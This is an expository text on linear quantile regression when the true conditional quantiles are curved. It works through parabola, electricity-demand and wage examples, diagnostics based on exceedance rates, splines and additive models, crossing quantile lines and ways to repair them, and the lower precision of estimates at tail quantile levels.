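When the true conditional quantile is curved, the best straight line can be made to fit better in one part of a predictor's range only by fitting worse in another. Electricity demand, for example, rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of cooling, so no straight line in temperature can follow its quantiles.

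### A parabola and a flat line

Let $X$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $Y = X^2 + U$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $X$. The true 0.9 quantile of $Y$ given $X = x$ is $x^2 + 0.9$. A line with slope $b$ and its mirror image with slope $-b$ have the same expected pinball loss here, and since the loss is convex, the flat line halfway between them does at least as well. So the best line is flat, and we only need to find its height $c$.

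The condition for the intercept requires coverage of 0.9 on average. If $c$ lies between 1 and 2, the outcome cannot exceed it while $|x|$ is below $a=\sqrt{c-1}$. For larger $|x|$ the coverage is $c-x^2$. The average over all $x$ is therefore

$$a+\int_a^1(c-x^2)\,dx=\tfrac23+a^2-\tfrac23a^3=0.9,$$

which gives $a\approx0.637$ and $c\approx1.405$.

| Distance of $x$ from 0 | True 0.9 quantile | Best line | Coverage |
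|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.405 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.405 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | 1.405 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.405 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 1.405 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.405 | 41% |

Someone who bought reserves using this forecast would never run short in the middle 64% of cases but would run short more than a quarter of the time in the other 36%. The expected loss is 0.076, compared with 0.045 for the true quantile. More data would not narrow the gap, because the fitted line converges to 1.405.

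### What the fitted line approximates

If the true quantile is not linear, the fitted line still has the lowest expected pinball loss of any line. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004) found that description unsatisfying outside forecasting, since most economists want to know the quantile itself and have no interest in an asymmetric loss. In *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, they asked how the line relates to the true quantile.

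The answer follows from the formula for excess loss, the integral of $F(s)-\tau$ from the quantile to the forecast. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the height of the line above the true quantile $q_\tau(x)$. The difference $F(s)-\tau$ is the probability between the quantile and $s$, which is itself an integral of the density $f$. Combining the two integrals gives the excess loss at $x$ as

$$w(x)\,\Delta(x)^2,\qquad w(x)=\int_0^1(1-u)\,f\big(q_\tau(x)+u\,\Delta(x)\,\big|\,x\big)\,du .$$

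The line that minimises the expected pinball loss also minimises $E[w(X)\,\Delta(X)^2]$, a weighted mean squared gap between the line and the true quantile. This result assumes that the outcome has a conditional density, that the outcome, its conditional quantile and the predictors have finite means, and that the best line is unique. Similarly, the least squares line minimises the unweighted mean squared gap to the true conditional mean. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also presents quantile regression as a linear approximation to a quantile function that need not be linear.

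The weight $w(x)$ averages the density between the true quantile and the line, counting values near the quantile most. If the density hardly changes over that interval, $w(x)$ is close to half the density at the quantile. Angrist and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by $|\Delta(x)|/6$ times the steepest slope of the density.

A value of $x$ also counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The line therefore fits best where predictor values are common and outcomes are dense near the quantile. In a location-scale model the density at the quantile is inversely proportional to the spread, so conditions with twice the spread get about half the weight. This is a problem for anyone who buys reserves, because shortages are often most costly in rare and volatile conditions.

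For example, suppose median demand is 100 units on mild days, 110 on warm days and 140 on hot days, and actual demand is uniformly distributed within 50 units of the median. Mild and warm days each make up 49% of the year, and hot days make up 2%. If we code mild, warm and hot days as 0, 1 and 2, the best line for the median predicts 99.3, 111.4 and 123.4. The line is within 1.4 units of the true median on 98% of days, but it is nearly 17 units too low on hot days, where its coverage is 33% instead of 50%.

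The half-density approximation can be poor if the gap is large. In the parabola example, it weights all $x$ equally and puts the flat line at 1.233, the average of the true quantiles, but that line covers only 82% of outcomes. The density drops to zero 0.1 above the 0.9 quantile, so the exact weight at $x=0$ is about 0.18, not 0.5. Raising the line therefore adds little loss in the middle of the range, and the exact weights put the line at 1.405.

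Because the weights depend on how common each $x$ is, the best line can change when the distribution of $X$ changes, even if the relation between $X$ and $Y$ does not. If $x$ later took only values more than 0.5 away from zero, coverage of the line at 1.405 would fall from 90% to 80%, and the best line would be at 1.571. Angrist and colleagues make the same point about stratified samples, which deliberately over-represent some groups. A correctly specified linear model would not have this problem, since its line matches the true quantile at every $x$.

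### Wages and schooling in the 1980 census

Angrist and colleagues tested the approximation on 65,023 American-born men aged 40 to 49 from the 1980 census. They predicted the logarithm of weekly pay from years of schooling alone. Schooling takes few distinct values and the sample is large, so they could estimate the quantiles separately at each level of schooling and compare them with the fitted lines.

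An early version of the paper says that the lines described the quantiles "reasonably well". The paper also fits lines directly to the estimated quantiles by least squares, weighting each level of schooling only by its number of men. These lines nearly coincided with the quantile regression lines because the density weights varied little with schooling. Most of the variation in the total weight came from the number of men at each level, and the largest weight fell on 12 years of schooling, the level reached by finishing high school.

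The fit was worse at high levels of schooling. There the true 0.9 quantile lay above its line and the true 0.1 quantile below its own, so the lines made pay look less unequal among highly educated men than it was. A second set of models, which also included race and work experience, shows the consequence for the gap between the 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles of log pay:

| Men in the 1980 sample | Gap between estimated quantiles | Gap between linear fits |
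|---|---|---|
| All | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 12 years of schooling | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| 16 years of schooling | 1.26 | 1.19 |

Averaged over everyone, the linear model is almost exact, but it nearly erases the difference between the two groups. A gap of 1.09 means the 90th percentile of pay is 3.0 times the 10th, and a gap of 1.26 means it is 3.5 times. The linear fits give 3.2 and 3.3. This error matters little to an economist tracking overall inequality, but a lender using the model to forecast the low end of graduates' pay would be too optimistic.

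Misspecification also affects confidence bands. For the 1980 schooling coefficients, bands computed by assuming the linear model is correct were 26% narrower than bands that allow for a curved quantile.

### Finding the curve in exceedance rates

With census data, Angrist and colleagues could see the true quantiles almost directly, but a forecaster usually has only one outcome for each combination of predictors. The forecaster can instead check coverage by dividing a predictor's range into bins and plotting the share of outcomes above the forecast in each one.

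In the parabola example, ten bins of equal width from −1 to 1 have expected exceedance rates of 41%, 9%, six zeros, 9% and 41%. With 1,000 observations, each bin holds about 100, so the two outermost bins would have about 41 exceedances each and the six middle bins would have none. These counts are far outside the range of 5 to 16 consistent with a rate of 10%. A U shape like this means the quantile bends upwards, and an upside-down U means it bends downwards.

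This plot is informative even on the training data, unlike overall coverage, because fitting the line does not remove a U shape. New data are still better, because a flexible model can fit the training outcomes in every bin and fail on later ones. A plot against a variable left out of the model can also show a plain trend, which suggests adding that variable.

The *qgam* software for fitting curved quantile models (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2020) draws a plot of this kind, with ten bins and 95% binomial intervals, but orders the cases by the forecast instead of by a predictor. That is useful if errors grow with the forecast, but it would miss the parabola completely, since the flat line gives every case the same forecast. Making one plot for each important predictor is safer. Some bins will fall outside their intervals by chance, so a smooth pattern across neighbouring bins is stronger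 evidence of misfit than a single outlying bin.

Detecting an interaction requires a grid of two predictors. Suppose exceedances are too frequent on hot working days and too rare on hot holidays. Averaging can hide both errors in a plot against temperature alone or against the kind of day alone. But even with 40 cases in each of the 25 cells of a five-by-five grid, each cell should contain only four exceedances at τ = 0.9, so grids are practical only for a few suspected pairs.

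The regression check on exceedances can also detect curvature if it includes squares and products of the predictors. Fitted quantiles that cross are another warning sign. *Bootstrap inference for quantile-based modal regression* (2020) treats a large number of crossings as evidence of misspecification and recommends adding curved terms.

### Polynomials, interactions and regimes

Adding $x^2$ as a predictor removes the error in the parabola example. The true quantile, $0.9 + x^2$, is then a weighted sum of the predictors, so coverage becomes 90% at every $x$ and the expected loss falls to 0.045. The same linear program fits the model.

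Each additional power of the predictor adds one coefficient. A forecaster can raise the degree until the pinball loss on later data stops falling. The predictor should be rescaled first, because high powers of a temperature in degrees are very large and nearly proportional to one another.

Polynomials are least reliable outside the range of the data. Let $Y=|X|+U$, with $X$ and $U$ as before, so that the median is $|x|+0.5$, which is V-shaped, like the response of demand to temperature. The best polynomial of degree six stays within 0.09 of the true median between −1 and 1. At $x=1.5$, where the true median is 2.0, the best polynomials of degree two, four and six give 2.8, 0.2 and 8.2, so a better fit inside the range does not make extrapolation safer.

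An interaction is the product of two predictors, and it lets the effect of one depend on the other. The product of temperature and a working-day indicator, for example, gives temperature one slope on working days and another on holidays. With 20 predictors, adding all 190 pairwise products and 20 squares raises the number of coefficients, including the intercept, from 21 to 231. By the rule of thumb that τ should be at least $15p/n$ from 0 and 1, estimating the 0.975 quantile would then take 138,600 observations instead of 12,600. So it makes sense to add only a few products, chosen using knowledge of the subject, or to put a lasso penalty on a longer list. A product can also force an extrapolation even when each predictor is within its usual range. If the data include very cold evenings and windless evenings but none that were both, the forecast for a very cold, windless evening depends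 on the assumed form of the product.

A regime indicator is a yes-or-no variable for being past a threshold, such as a temperature above 20 degrees or a market price at its legal cap. It adds one coefficient if it shifts only the intercept, and doubles the number of coefficients if every slope may differ between regimes. It suits relationships that jump, but is crude for smooth curves. In the parabola example, an indicator for $|x|>0.5$ gives two flat levels, 0.98 and 1.57, and coverage at the ends of the range rises only from 41% to 57%. The forecast also jumps by 0.59 when $x$ passes the threshold.

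A forecaster can choose the threshold by comparing losses on later data, but a threshold that leaves few cases on one side leaves few exceedances there for estimating a high quantile. Beyond the range of the data, the model extends the outermost regime, and no indicator can represent a regime that has not yet occurred.

### Splines

A spline consists of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. The simplest spline is a broken line, in which a knot at $k$ adds the predictor $(x-k)^+$. This predictor is zero up to $k$ and then rises with slope one, so its coefficient is the change in slope at $k$.

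For the parabola, a single knot at zero lowers the expected loss from 0.076 to 0.048. Coverage now ranges from 73%, at the centre and the two ends, to 98% halfway between. With knots at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the range narrows to 86–92%, and the loss exceeds the smallest possible value by 0.0002. Halving the distance between knots cuts the largest gap to a quarter and the excess loss to a sixteenth. Cubic pieces give a smoother curve, and their error shrinks even faster when the true quantile function is smooth.

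Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) show in *Conditional Quantile Processes Based on Series or Many Regressors* that the fitted function approaches any sufficiently smooth quantile function if the number of terms grows at a suitable rate with the sample size. The average error shrinks as fast as any method can achieve for both polynomials and splines, and for splines the largest error anywhere in the range does too. This favours splines in forecasting, where a large error at one end can matter more than a slightly better average.

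A piecewise fit needs more coefficients than a straight line, and one must choose where to put the knots, the points where the pieces join. The fit is biased if there are too few knots and follows noise if there are too many. One can place a handful of knots at evenly spaced percentiles of the predictor, so that each piece has enough data, and compare different numbers of knots on later data. Alternatively, one can use more knots than necessary and penalise roughness. For broken lines, a natural penalty is the sum of the absolute changes of slope. As with the lasso, the problem is still a linear program, and Koenker mentions applications with several thousand coefficients.

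Outside the range of the data, a broken line continues its last piece. At $x=1.5$ the parabola's true 0.9 quantile is 3.15, and the broken lines with one and three knots give 2.23 and 2.61, which are too low but not wildly so. An ordinary cubic spline continues its last cubic piece, and its error can grow as quickly as a polynomial's, so many programs offer a "natural" version that is straight beyond the outermost knots.

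### Additive models with roughness penalties

Even a smooth function can be hard to estimate when it has many predictors, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. The best possible error for a function with two derivatives and $d$ predictors shrinks roughly like $n^{-2/(4+d)}$. Halving the error takes about six times as much data with one predictor and 128 times as much with ten.

An additive model avoids it by assuming that the quantile is a sum of separate curves,

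$$Q_\tau(Y\mid x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_m(x_m).$$

If each curve is a spline, the model is still an ordinary linear quantile regression on all the spline terms, as *On Bayesian quantile regression curve fitting via auxiliary variables* (2012) points out. Eight predictors with ten terms each give 80 terms, whereas a grid with ten values of each predictor would have 100 million cells. Some of the curves can be straight lines or indicators instead.

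Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, start from a penalised loss of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_\tau\big(y_i-Q_\tau(Y\mid x_i)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^m\gamma_j\,R(f_j),$$

up to scaling constants. Here $R(f_j)$ measures the roughness of a curve, typically by the integral of its squared second derivative, and $\gamma_j$ sets the strength of the penalty. With that measure, a very large $\gamma_j$ turns the curve into a straight line, so the ordinary linear model is a special case. The number of knots then matters less, provided it is generous, because the penalty controls how much the curve really bends.

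The software from Fasiolo and colleagues reports how much of the available flexibility each curve uses. In one model of median evening demand among 247 Sydney households, the temperature curve used 8.2 of its 9 degrees of freedom, a sign that it needed more basis functions. The researchers suggest raising the number to 20, but add that one might hesitate to do so at τ = 0.9, where data are sparser. Curvature can also grow towards the tails, so a high quantile may need more flexibility than the median while having less data to support it.

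The same example shows that an additive model can easily extrapolate without warning. The training data run from July to March, and the seasonal curve is cyclic, so it joins up at the new year. The model therefore produces a seasonal effect for April to June, although it has no observations from those months. Fasiolo and colleagues even interpret the shape of demand at about day 120 of the year, which is 30 April. That part of the curve comes from the penalty, the smoothness assumption and the data on either side of the gap.

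### How much of the work a program can do

Someone has to suspect a curve before adding a term for it by hand. A threshold can lie anywhere, and a product can involve any number of predictors, so no finite list of terms covers every possible nonlinearity. A forecaster who tries fifty terms and keeps the three that look best will also have fitted some noise.

Fasiolo and colleagues argue that modelling becomes too laborious and subjective for routine use if people have to choose the smoothing by hand. Two members of the team worked for Électricité de France, the country's main electricity producer, and ran into this problem during an international forecasting competition in 2014, when no existing program for additive quantile models met their needs. They improvised a method that fitted one additive model to the mean of the load and another to its variance, then used the fitted curves as predictors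 in a linear quantile regression at each quantile level. The method came first in both the load and the price contests, so a linear quantile regression can do very well if a program has already found the curves.

The later method fits the curves to the quantile directly and chooses every $\gamma_j$ automatically. It treats the penalties as Bayesian priors and picks the strengths that approximately maximize how plausible the data are. It also replaces the pinball loss with a smooth version to make this search fast. In tests on electricity load from the competition, Britain and France, it had a lower pinball loss than both the improvised method and gradient boosting, which builds a forecast by adding up many small models. Fitting one quantile level took about 2 seconds on the competition data, plus 20 seconds for a preliminary model used at all levels, while choosing the number of boosting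 steps took from 80 seconds to more than 20 minutes.

These tests covered only one half-hour of the day and levels from 0.05 to 0.95. They did not include a plain linear model, so they do not measure how much the curves themselves improved the forecasts. Automated fitting also relies on assumptions. In a data set on motorcycle accidents, acceleration hardly varies in the first 10 milliseconds and varies a great deal afterwards. When the software ignored this change in spread, the smoothed loss put the 0.9 curve far above every early observation, although about one in ten should have been above it. Modelling the spread as well corrected the error, but users have to know to request it. The plot of exceedance rates against time would have shown the problem.

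An additive model also misses interactions unless someone specifies them. Suppose two predictors are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and the median is their product. In the usual symmetric cases, the best additive model for the median is then a constant, however flexible its curves, because neither predictor has any effect on average. Additive models can include joint curves for chosen pairs, or a separate temperature curve for each kind of day, but someone has to choose the pairs. Forests and neural networks can detect interactions without anyone specifying which predictors to combine, but they need enough data in which the combinations occur.

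## Fitted quantile lines that cross

A linear quantile regression fits each quantile level separately, so the line for a lower level can cross above the line for a higher one. Suppose a model forecasts today's electricity price from yesterday's price $x$. Its 10% line is $20+0.9x$ and its 90% line is $60+0.5x$. If yesterday's price was 50, the forecasts are 65 and 85. At $x=100$ both lines give 110. At $x=120$ the 10% forecast is 128, which is higher than the 90% forecast of 120.

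Taken literally, these forecasts give the price a 90% probability of being at or below 120 but only a 10% probability of being at or below 128, which leaves −80% for the prices in between. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) treats this as a failure of validity, not just a numerical inconvenience. The forecasts are suspect even before the lines meet. At $x=95$, the forecasts are in the right order, but the 80% interval is only 2 units wide.

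### Where the lines meet

Two lines with different slopes always meet somewhere. Here the gap between them is $40-0.4x$, so they cross at $x=100$, and the crossing affects no forecast if yesterday's price never exceeds 90. Because the gap is linear, with one predictor, lines that are in order at its lowest and highest values are in order everywhere between, as *Pyramid quantile regression* (2016) points out. With several predictors, it is enough to check the corners of the region they can occupy.

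If a predictor can take any real value, whatever the values of the others, linear quantiles can be correct at every level only if that predictor's slope is the same at every level. The online notes *4.1 Drawbacks* give an exception in which the predictors, $z$ and $z^2$, depend on each other. The quantiles never cross if only the intercept and the coefficient of $z^2$ rise with τ, because $z^2$ cannot be negative.

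Fitted lines are always in order at one point, the average of the predictors in the training data. The manual of the econometrics program EViews credits this result to a 1982 paper by Bassett and Koenker. It follows from an identity for the pinball loss,

$$\rho_{\tau_2}(u)-\rho_{\tau_1}(u)=(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,u .$$

Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the fitted coefficients at levels $\tau_1<\tau_2$. Each has the lowest total loss at its own level, so exchanging them cannot reduce the combined loss. With the identity, this condition becomes

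$$(\tau_2-\tau_1)\sum_i x_i'(b_2-b_1)\ge 0,$$

and dividing by $n(\tau_2-\tau_1)$ gives $\bar x'b_2\ge\bar x'b_1$. The proof does not require the model to be right. If the two price lines came from the same data, yesterday's price averaged at most 100 in those data. A lasso penalty of equal strength at both levels cancels out of the argument, but penalties of different strengths do not, so choosing λ separately for each level gives up the guarantee.

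### Noise, misspecification and extrapolation

Fitted lines for neighbouring quantile levels can cross through sampling noise alone, because the true gap between them is small. With 1,000 observations, one predictor, and normal errors that do not depend on it, the usual large-sample approximation gives the fitted 0.50 and 0.51 lines about a 16% chance of being in the wrong order three standard deviations from the predictor's mean. With 4,000 observations, the chance is about 2%. These reversals are typically a hundredth of the errors' standard deviation, and the 0.1 and 0.9 lines are practically never reversed.

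Kono (2025), in *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression with Shape Constraints*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 107 auctions each, in which the true quantiles of the bids were linear and did not cross. The quantiles from an existing estimator still crossed in nearly 10% of the data sets. This kind of crossing disappears with enough data. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) proves, for a finite set of quantile levels, that the probability of any crossing goes to zero as the estimation error shrinks, provided the gaps between the true quantiles are positive.

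Misspecification can make lines cross however much data there are. Suppose the error in a wind forecast is uniformly distributed within 10 megawatts of zero on windy days, within 2 on breezy days and within 1 on calm days. Windy and breezy days each make up 49% of the year and calm days 2%. If we code the three kinds of day as 0, 1 and 2, these are the true quantiles and the best lines:

| Kind of day | True 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles | Best 0.1 line | Best 0.9 line |
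|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | −8.0 and 8.0 | −7.3 | 7.3 |
| Breezy | −1.6 and 1.6 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Calm | −0.8 and 0.8 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

The spread falls steeply and then levels off, which a straight line cannot follow. Calm days are too rare to correct the fit, so the forecasts for those days are in reverse order, with lower quantiles above higher ones. Adding the square of the code as a predictor would make all six quantiles exact.

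Extrapolation is a separate cause of crossing. If prices in the training data ranged from 30 to 90, the price lines could describe every training day well and still cross on the first day after a price of 120. Koenker's textbook describes it as somewhat reassuring that crossing is usually confined to outlying regions of the predictors. This is less reassuring for a forecaster, since forecasts often matter most on unusual days.

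A small crossing between adjacent quantile levels is probably noise, while a large one between distant levels, well inside the range of the training data, suggests that the model is missing a curve or interaction. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) offers a formal test. It checks whether sorting the fitted quantiles into increasing order moves any of them outside a confidence band drawn around the original fit, which covers all levels and predictor values at once. If it does, noise is an unlikely explanation. The test is conservative, so passing it does not establish that the model is right.

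### The objection to linear autoregression

In a quantile autoregression the predictors are past values of the outcome, so a forecaster cannot assume that they will stay in a range where the quantile lines do not cross. Koenker concedes that if the slope depends on τ, the lines must cross somewhere within the range of the series. The linear form can therefore only be a local approximation.

Quantile lines can reverse their order at values that occur often. Koenker illustrates the model with a series whose intercept is the standard normal quantile and whose slope is $0.5+5\tau$ up to τ = 0.1 and 1 above it. With $y$ as the previous value, the line is $-1.64+0.75y$ at τ = 0.05 and $-1.28+y$ at τ = 0.1. They cross at $y=-1.45$, and below that point the 0.1 line is the lower of the two. The series has mean zero and a long-run standard deviation of about 4.9, so it will often be below the crossing.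 The simulated series is still well defined there, but the two lines do not give its 0.05 and 0.1 quantiles.

Crossing is not a problem for a series with natural bounds if the lines meet outside them. Otherwise, the quantiles have to be curved functions of the past values. Koenker mentions models based on copulas, functions that describe how two variables depend on each other apart from their individual distributions. A copula for today's and yesterday's values gives a proper distribution for today's value given yesterday's, so its quantiles cannot cross. The forecaster has to choose the family of copulas, and a poor choice misspecifies the model in a different way.

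### Sorting the forecasts

The simplest repair is to sort the forecasts. For given predictor values, the forecaster computes the quantiles at all levels, then assigns the smallest value to the lowest level, the next smallest to the next level, and so on. At $x=120$ the 10% forecast becomes 120 and the 90% forecast becomes 128. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this rearrangement and use a fine, evenly spaced grid of levels.

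They prove that, at each value of the predictors, sorting never increases the error in the quantile curve as a whole. If $\hat Q$ is the fitted quantile as a function of τ, $\hat Q^*$ its sorted version and $Q_0$ the truth, then

$$\left(\int_0^1|\hat Q^*(\tau)-Q_0(\tau)|^p\,d\tau\right)^{1/p}\le\left(\int_0^1|\hat Q(\tau)-Q_0(\tau)|^p\,d\tau\right)^{1/p}$$

for every $p\ge1$, and the same holds for the largest error at any level. The result does not depend on the sample size or on how the forecaster obtained the estimates.

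The guarantee does not apply to each level separately. If the true quantiles at $x=120$ are 125 and 150, the unsorted forecasts of 128 and 120 are off by 3 and 30, and the sorted forecasts are off by 5 and 22. Sorting reduces the total error from 33 to 27 but makes the 10% forecast worse.

Sorting also lowers the pinball loss, by an amount that follows from the identity above. If the forecast $a$ at level $\tau_1$ exceeds the forecast $b$ at the higher level $\tau_2$, exchanging them reduces the sum of the two losses by $(\tau_2-\tau_1)(a-b)$, whatever the outcome. For the price forecasts, the reduction is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Both results provide a theoretical foundation for reordering, which *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues, 2019) dismissed as lacking a strong one.

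The gains in accuracy from sorting can be small. In simulations modelled on data about the earnings of Vietnam veterans, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that sorting reduced the largest error in the veterans' quantile curve by 14% on average, and the average error by 3%. For the much larger group of non-veterans, the reductions were 2% and practically zero. Isotonic regression, an alternative to sorting, replaces reversed forecasts with their average. It would turn 128 and 120 into 124 and 124, an 80% interval of zero width. Sorting did slightly better in the simulations, by up to 4 percentage points.

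Sorting does not correct the misspecification that causes a crossing. On calm days in the wind example, sorting the reversed forecasts gives an interval from −3.5 to 3.5. The errors never exceed 1, so the supposed 80% interval covers every outcome and is more than four times as wide as it should be. Similarly, the interval from the sorted price forecasts narrows to zero at $x=100$ and then widens again, reaching 20 at $x=150$, only because the lines continue after they cross.

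The sorted forecasts are also no longer linear. The 10% forecast follows one line up to $x=100$ and the other beyond it, so neither set of coefficients describes all of it. Kono adds that sorting can undo other restrictions, such as a requirement that output never falls as inputs rise. Someone who needs only forecasts can accept these drawbacks, since issuing reversed quantiles has no advantage. It is still useful to record the share of quantiles that need reordering, which *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) reports, because an increase on new data is a reason to re-examine the model.

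### Fitting the levels together

Another approach prevents crossing during the fit. Bondell, Reich and Wang (2010), in *Noncrossing quantile regression curve estimation*, estimate the quantiles at all chosen levels together, constraining neighbouring quantiles to stay in order. With 5,000 observations and 99 levels, imposing that order separately at every observation would require 490,000 constraints. *A Roof Over Risk* (2026), a study of house prices in Hungary, explains that a change of parameters makes the problem more manageable.

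Rescale every predictor to run from 0 to 1, and let $d_0,d_1,\dots$ be the differences between the intercepts and slopes of two neighbouring levels. The gap between the quantiles is $d_0+\sum_jd_jx_j$. It is smallest when every predictor with a negative $d_j$ equals 1 and the others equal 0. The quantiles are therefore in order over the whole range exactly when

$$d_0+\sum_j\min(d_j,0)\ge0 .$$

This leaves 98 conditions for 99 levels, and the fit is still a linear program. If prices run from 0 to 150, the two price lines have $d_0=40$ and $d_1=-60$. Their sum is −20, so a joint fit would have to change at least one of the lines.

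Bondell and colleagues show that the joint fit equals the ordinary one when the ordinary lines do not cross, and that the two have the same large-sample properties under standard conditions. Those conditions do not cover badly misspecified lines. In the wind example, joint fitting moves the 0.9 line to 7.0, 3.5 and 0 megawatts, and the 0.1 line to the negatives of those values. On breezy days the interval now extends 3.5 megawatts either side of zero, though errors there never exceed 2, and on calm days it has no width. Joint fitting therefore removes a crossing that affected 2% of days but makes the forecasts worse on nearly half of all days. Average coverage of the 0.9 line also rises to 91.7%, because the constraint overrides the condition that normally fixes the intercept. *Non-crossing convex quantile regression* (2022) warns of this side effect.

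The larger the region over which the quantiles must stay in order, the closer the fitted planes must be to parallel. A box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of every predictor is larger than necessary, because it includes combinations that never occur. Joint fitting also makes the levels depend on each other, so adding a 0.99 quantile can change the median. *A Roof Over Risk* notes that the constraints act like a penalty on differences between levels. This steadies noisy estimates but causes problems when a predictor matters only at some levels.

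Kono's recent extension of the method imposes order at every level between 0 and 1, not just on a chosen grid. In simulations, it recovers the coefficients more accurately than either the ordinary fit or the method of Bondell and colleagues. *An Exact Pointwise Characterization for Total Variation Denoising in Quantile Regression* (2026) shows that estimates that follow a sequence in flat steps, with a penalty on the size of the jumps, stay in order without a constraint, even when fitted separately. Second-order trend filtering, a related method that gives smoother estimates, can still produce crossings.

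### Quantiles that are ordered by construction

The quantiles of a location-scale model cannot cross as long as the spread is positive. Xuming He proposed restricting quantile regression to this form in 1997. A model with ten coefficients for the centre, ten for the spread and one multiplier of the spread for each of 99 levels needs 119 numbers, whereas fitting ten coefficients separately at each level needs 990. The model assumes that the distribution has the same shape everywhere, which Chernozhukov and colleagues consider untrue of many data sets. A linear spread can also reach zero, as the gap between the price lines does, so the forecaster has to limit the range of the predictors or model the spread's logarithm.

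A more flexible model starts from the lowest quantile and adds a positive increment for each higher level. If each increment is the exponential of a weighted sum of predictors, the quantiles stay in order for any predictor values, even far outside the training data. But the higher quantiles are then no longer linear in the predictors, and fitting them is no longer a linear program. An error in a low quantile also carries over to the levels built on it.

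Increments can stay linear if the predictors are never negative, the intercept rises with τ and no slope falls as τ rises. A lemma in *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* covers this case. These conditions rule out any predictor that narrows the distribution. Union membership, whose coefficient for log pay falls as τ rises, would violate them, but an indicator for not being a member would satisfy them. Whether the conditions hold therefore depends on how the forecaster codes the data.

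Ando, Hoshino and Tsay (2026), in *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing*, avoid much of this dependence by working with quantiles at reference points instead of slopes. With one lagged value that ranges from 0 to 100, the reference points are 0 and 100. The model makes the quantiles at both points rise with τ, though the slope can rise or fall. Every forecast between the points is a weighted average of those two quantiles, so it also rises with τ.

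With more lags, the reference points in the main example move outside the data. If each lag lies between 0 and 100, the quantile lines must stay in order at a value of 200 with two lags and 1,000 with ten, so their slopes can differ only slightly. The method also needs known bounds, and a few extreme observations tighten the restriction for all the others. Ando and colleagues suggest building the region from the middle 90% of the data instead, which relaxes the restriction but allows crossings outside that region.

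*Parsimonious Quantile Regression of Financial Asset Tail Dynamics via Sequential Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the linear form with a neural network. For each day, the network produces four numbers, which set the location, the scale and the weights of the two tails. A fixed formula that increases with τ turns these numbers into quantiles, so the quantiles never cross. The four numbers are enough for any number of levels, but the quantiles will be wrong if the formula has the wrong shape.

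## Why the tails are hard to estimate and to represent

Linear quantile regression can go wrong at high quantile levels for two separate reasons. There may be too few outcomes near the quantile to estimate it precisely, and more data help with this. The quantile may also follow a curve, even though the median is nearly linear, and then no straight line can match it, however much data there is.

### How precision changes with the level

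Take $n$ independent outcomes and no predictors. The share of outcomes at or below the true quantile $q_\tau$ varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/n}$. Near the quantile, a short distance $h$ contains a share of about $f(q_\tau)h$ of the outcomes, where $f$ is the density. Dividing the error in the share by the density therefore gives the error in the quantile, and in large samples

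$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q_\tau)\approx\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q_\tau)^2}.$$

Arellano points out that the two parts of this formula have opposite effects in the tails. The numerator falls from 0.25 at the median to 0.0099 at τ = 0.99, which reduces the variance, but the density usually falls fast enough to make high quantiles less precise overall. For a standard normal outcome, $n$ times the variance is 1.57 at the median, 4.47 at τ = 0.95 and 13.9 at τ = 0.99. With 1,000 outcomes, the standard errors are 0.040, 0.067 and 0.118. If the outcome is instead uniform between 0 and 1, the density is constant, and the standard error of the 0.99 quantile is about a fifth of the median's.

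Heavy tails thin out slowly but over a very long range. In a Pareto distribution, $P(Y>y)=y^{-a}$ for $y\ge1$, the quantile is $(1-\tau)^{-1/a}$ and the density there is $a(1-\tau)/q_\tau$. As a fraction of the quantile, the standard error is

$$\frac1a\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{(1-\tau)\,n}} .$$

With $n$ = 1,000 and $a$ = 2, the relative standard error is 1.6% at the median and 16% at τ = 0.99. Estimating the 0.99 quantile as precisely as the median would take 99 times as many outcomes.

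The tail index here is $\xi=1/a$, the reciprocal of the exponent $a$, so a larger index means a heavier tail. Some authors call $a$ itself the tail index. The normal distribution has $\xi=0$, Student's t with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has $\xi=1/\nu$, and distributions with a finite upper limit, such as the uniform, have a negative index. A Pareto outcome has no finite mean when $\xi\ge 1$.

### Standard errors with predictors

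For a correctly specified linear model, the coefficients have the large-sample variance

$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}VH^{-1},\qquad H=E\big[f(x'\beta\mid x)\,xx'\big],\qquad V=\tau(1-\tau)\,E[xx'].$$

If the errors do not depend on the predictors, the density is the same at every predictor value and the formula reduces to the earlier variance times $E[xx']^{-1}$. With one predictor, the variance of the forecast is the variance without predictors times $1+z^2$, where $z$ is the distance from the predictor's mean in standard deviations. For 1,000 normal errors, the standard error of the 0.99 quantile, already large because the quantile is in the tail, rises from 0.118 at the predictor's mean to 0.264 two standard deviations away.

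The hard part of computing a standard error is the density. James Powell's method counts the observations within a distance $h$ of the fitted line:

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{2nh}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{|y_i-x_i'\hat\beta|\le h\}\,x_ix_i' .$$

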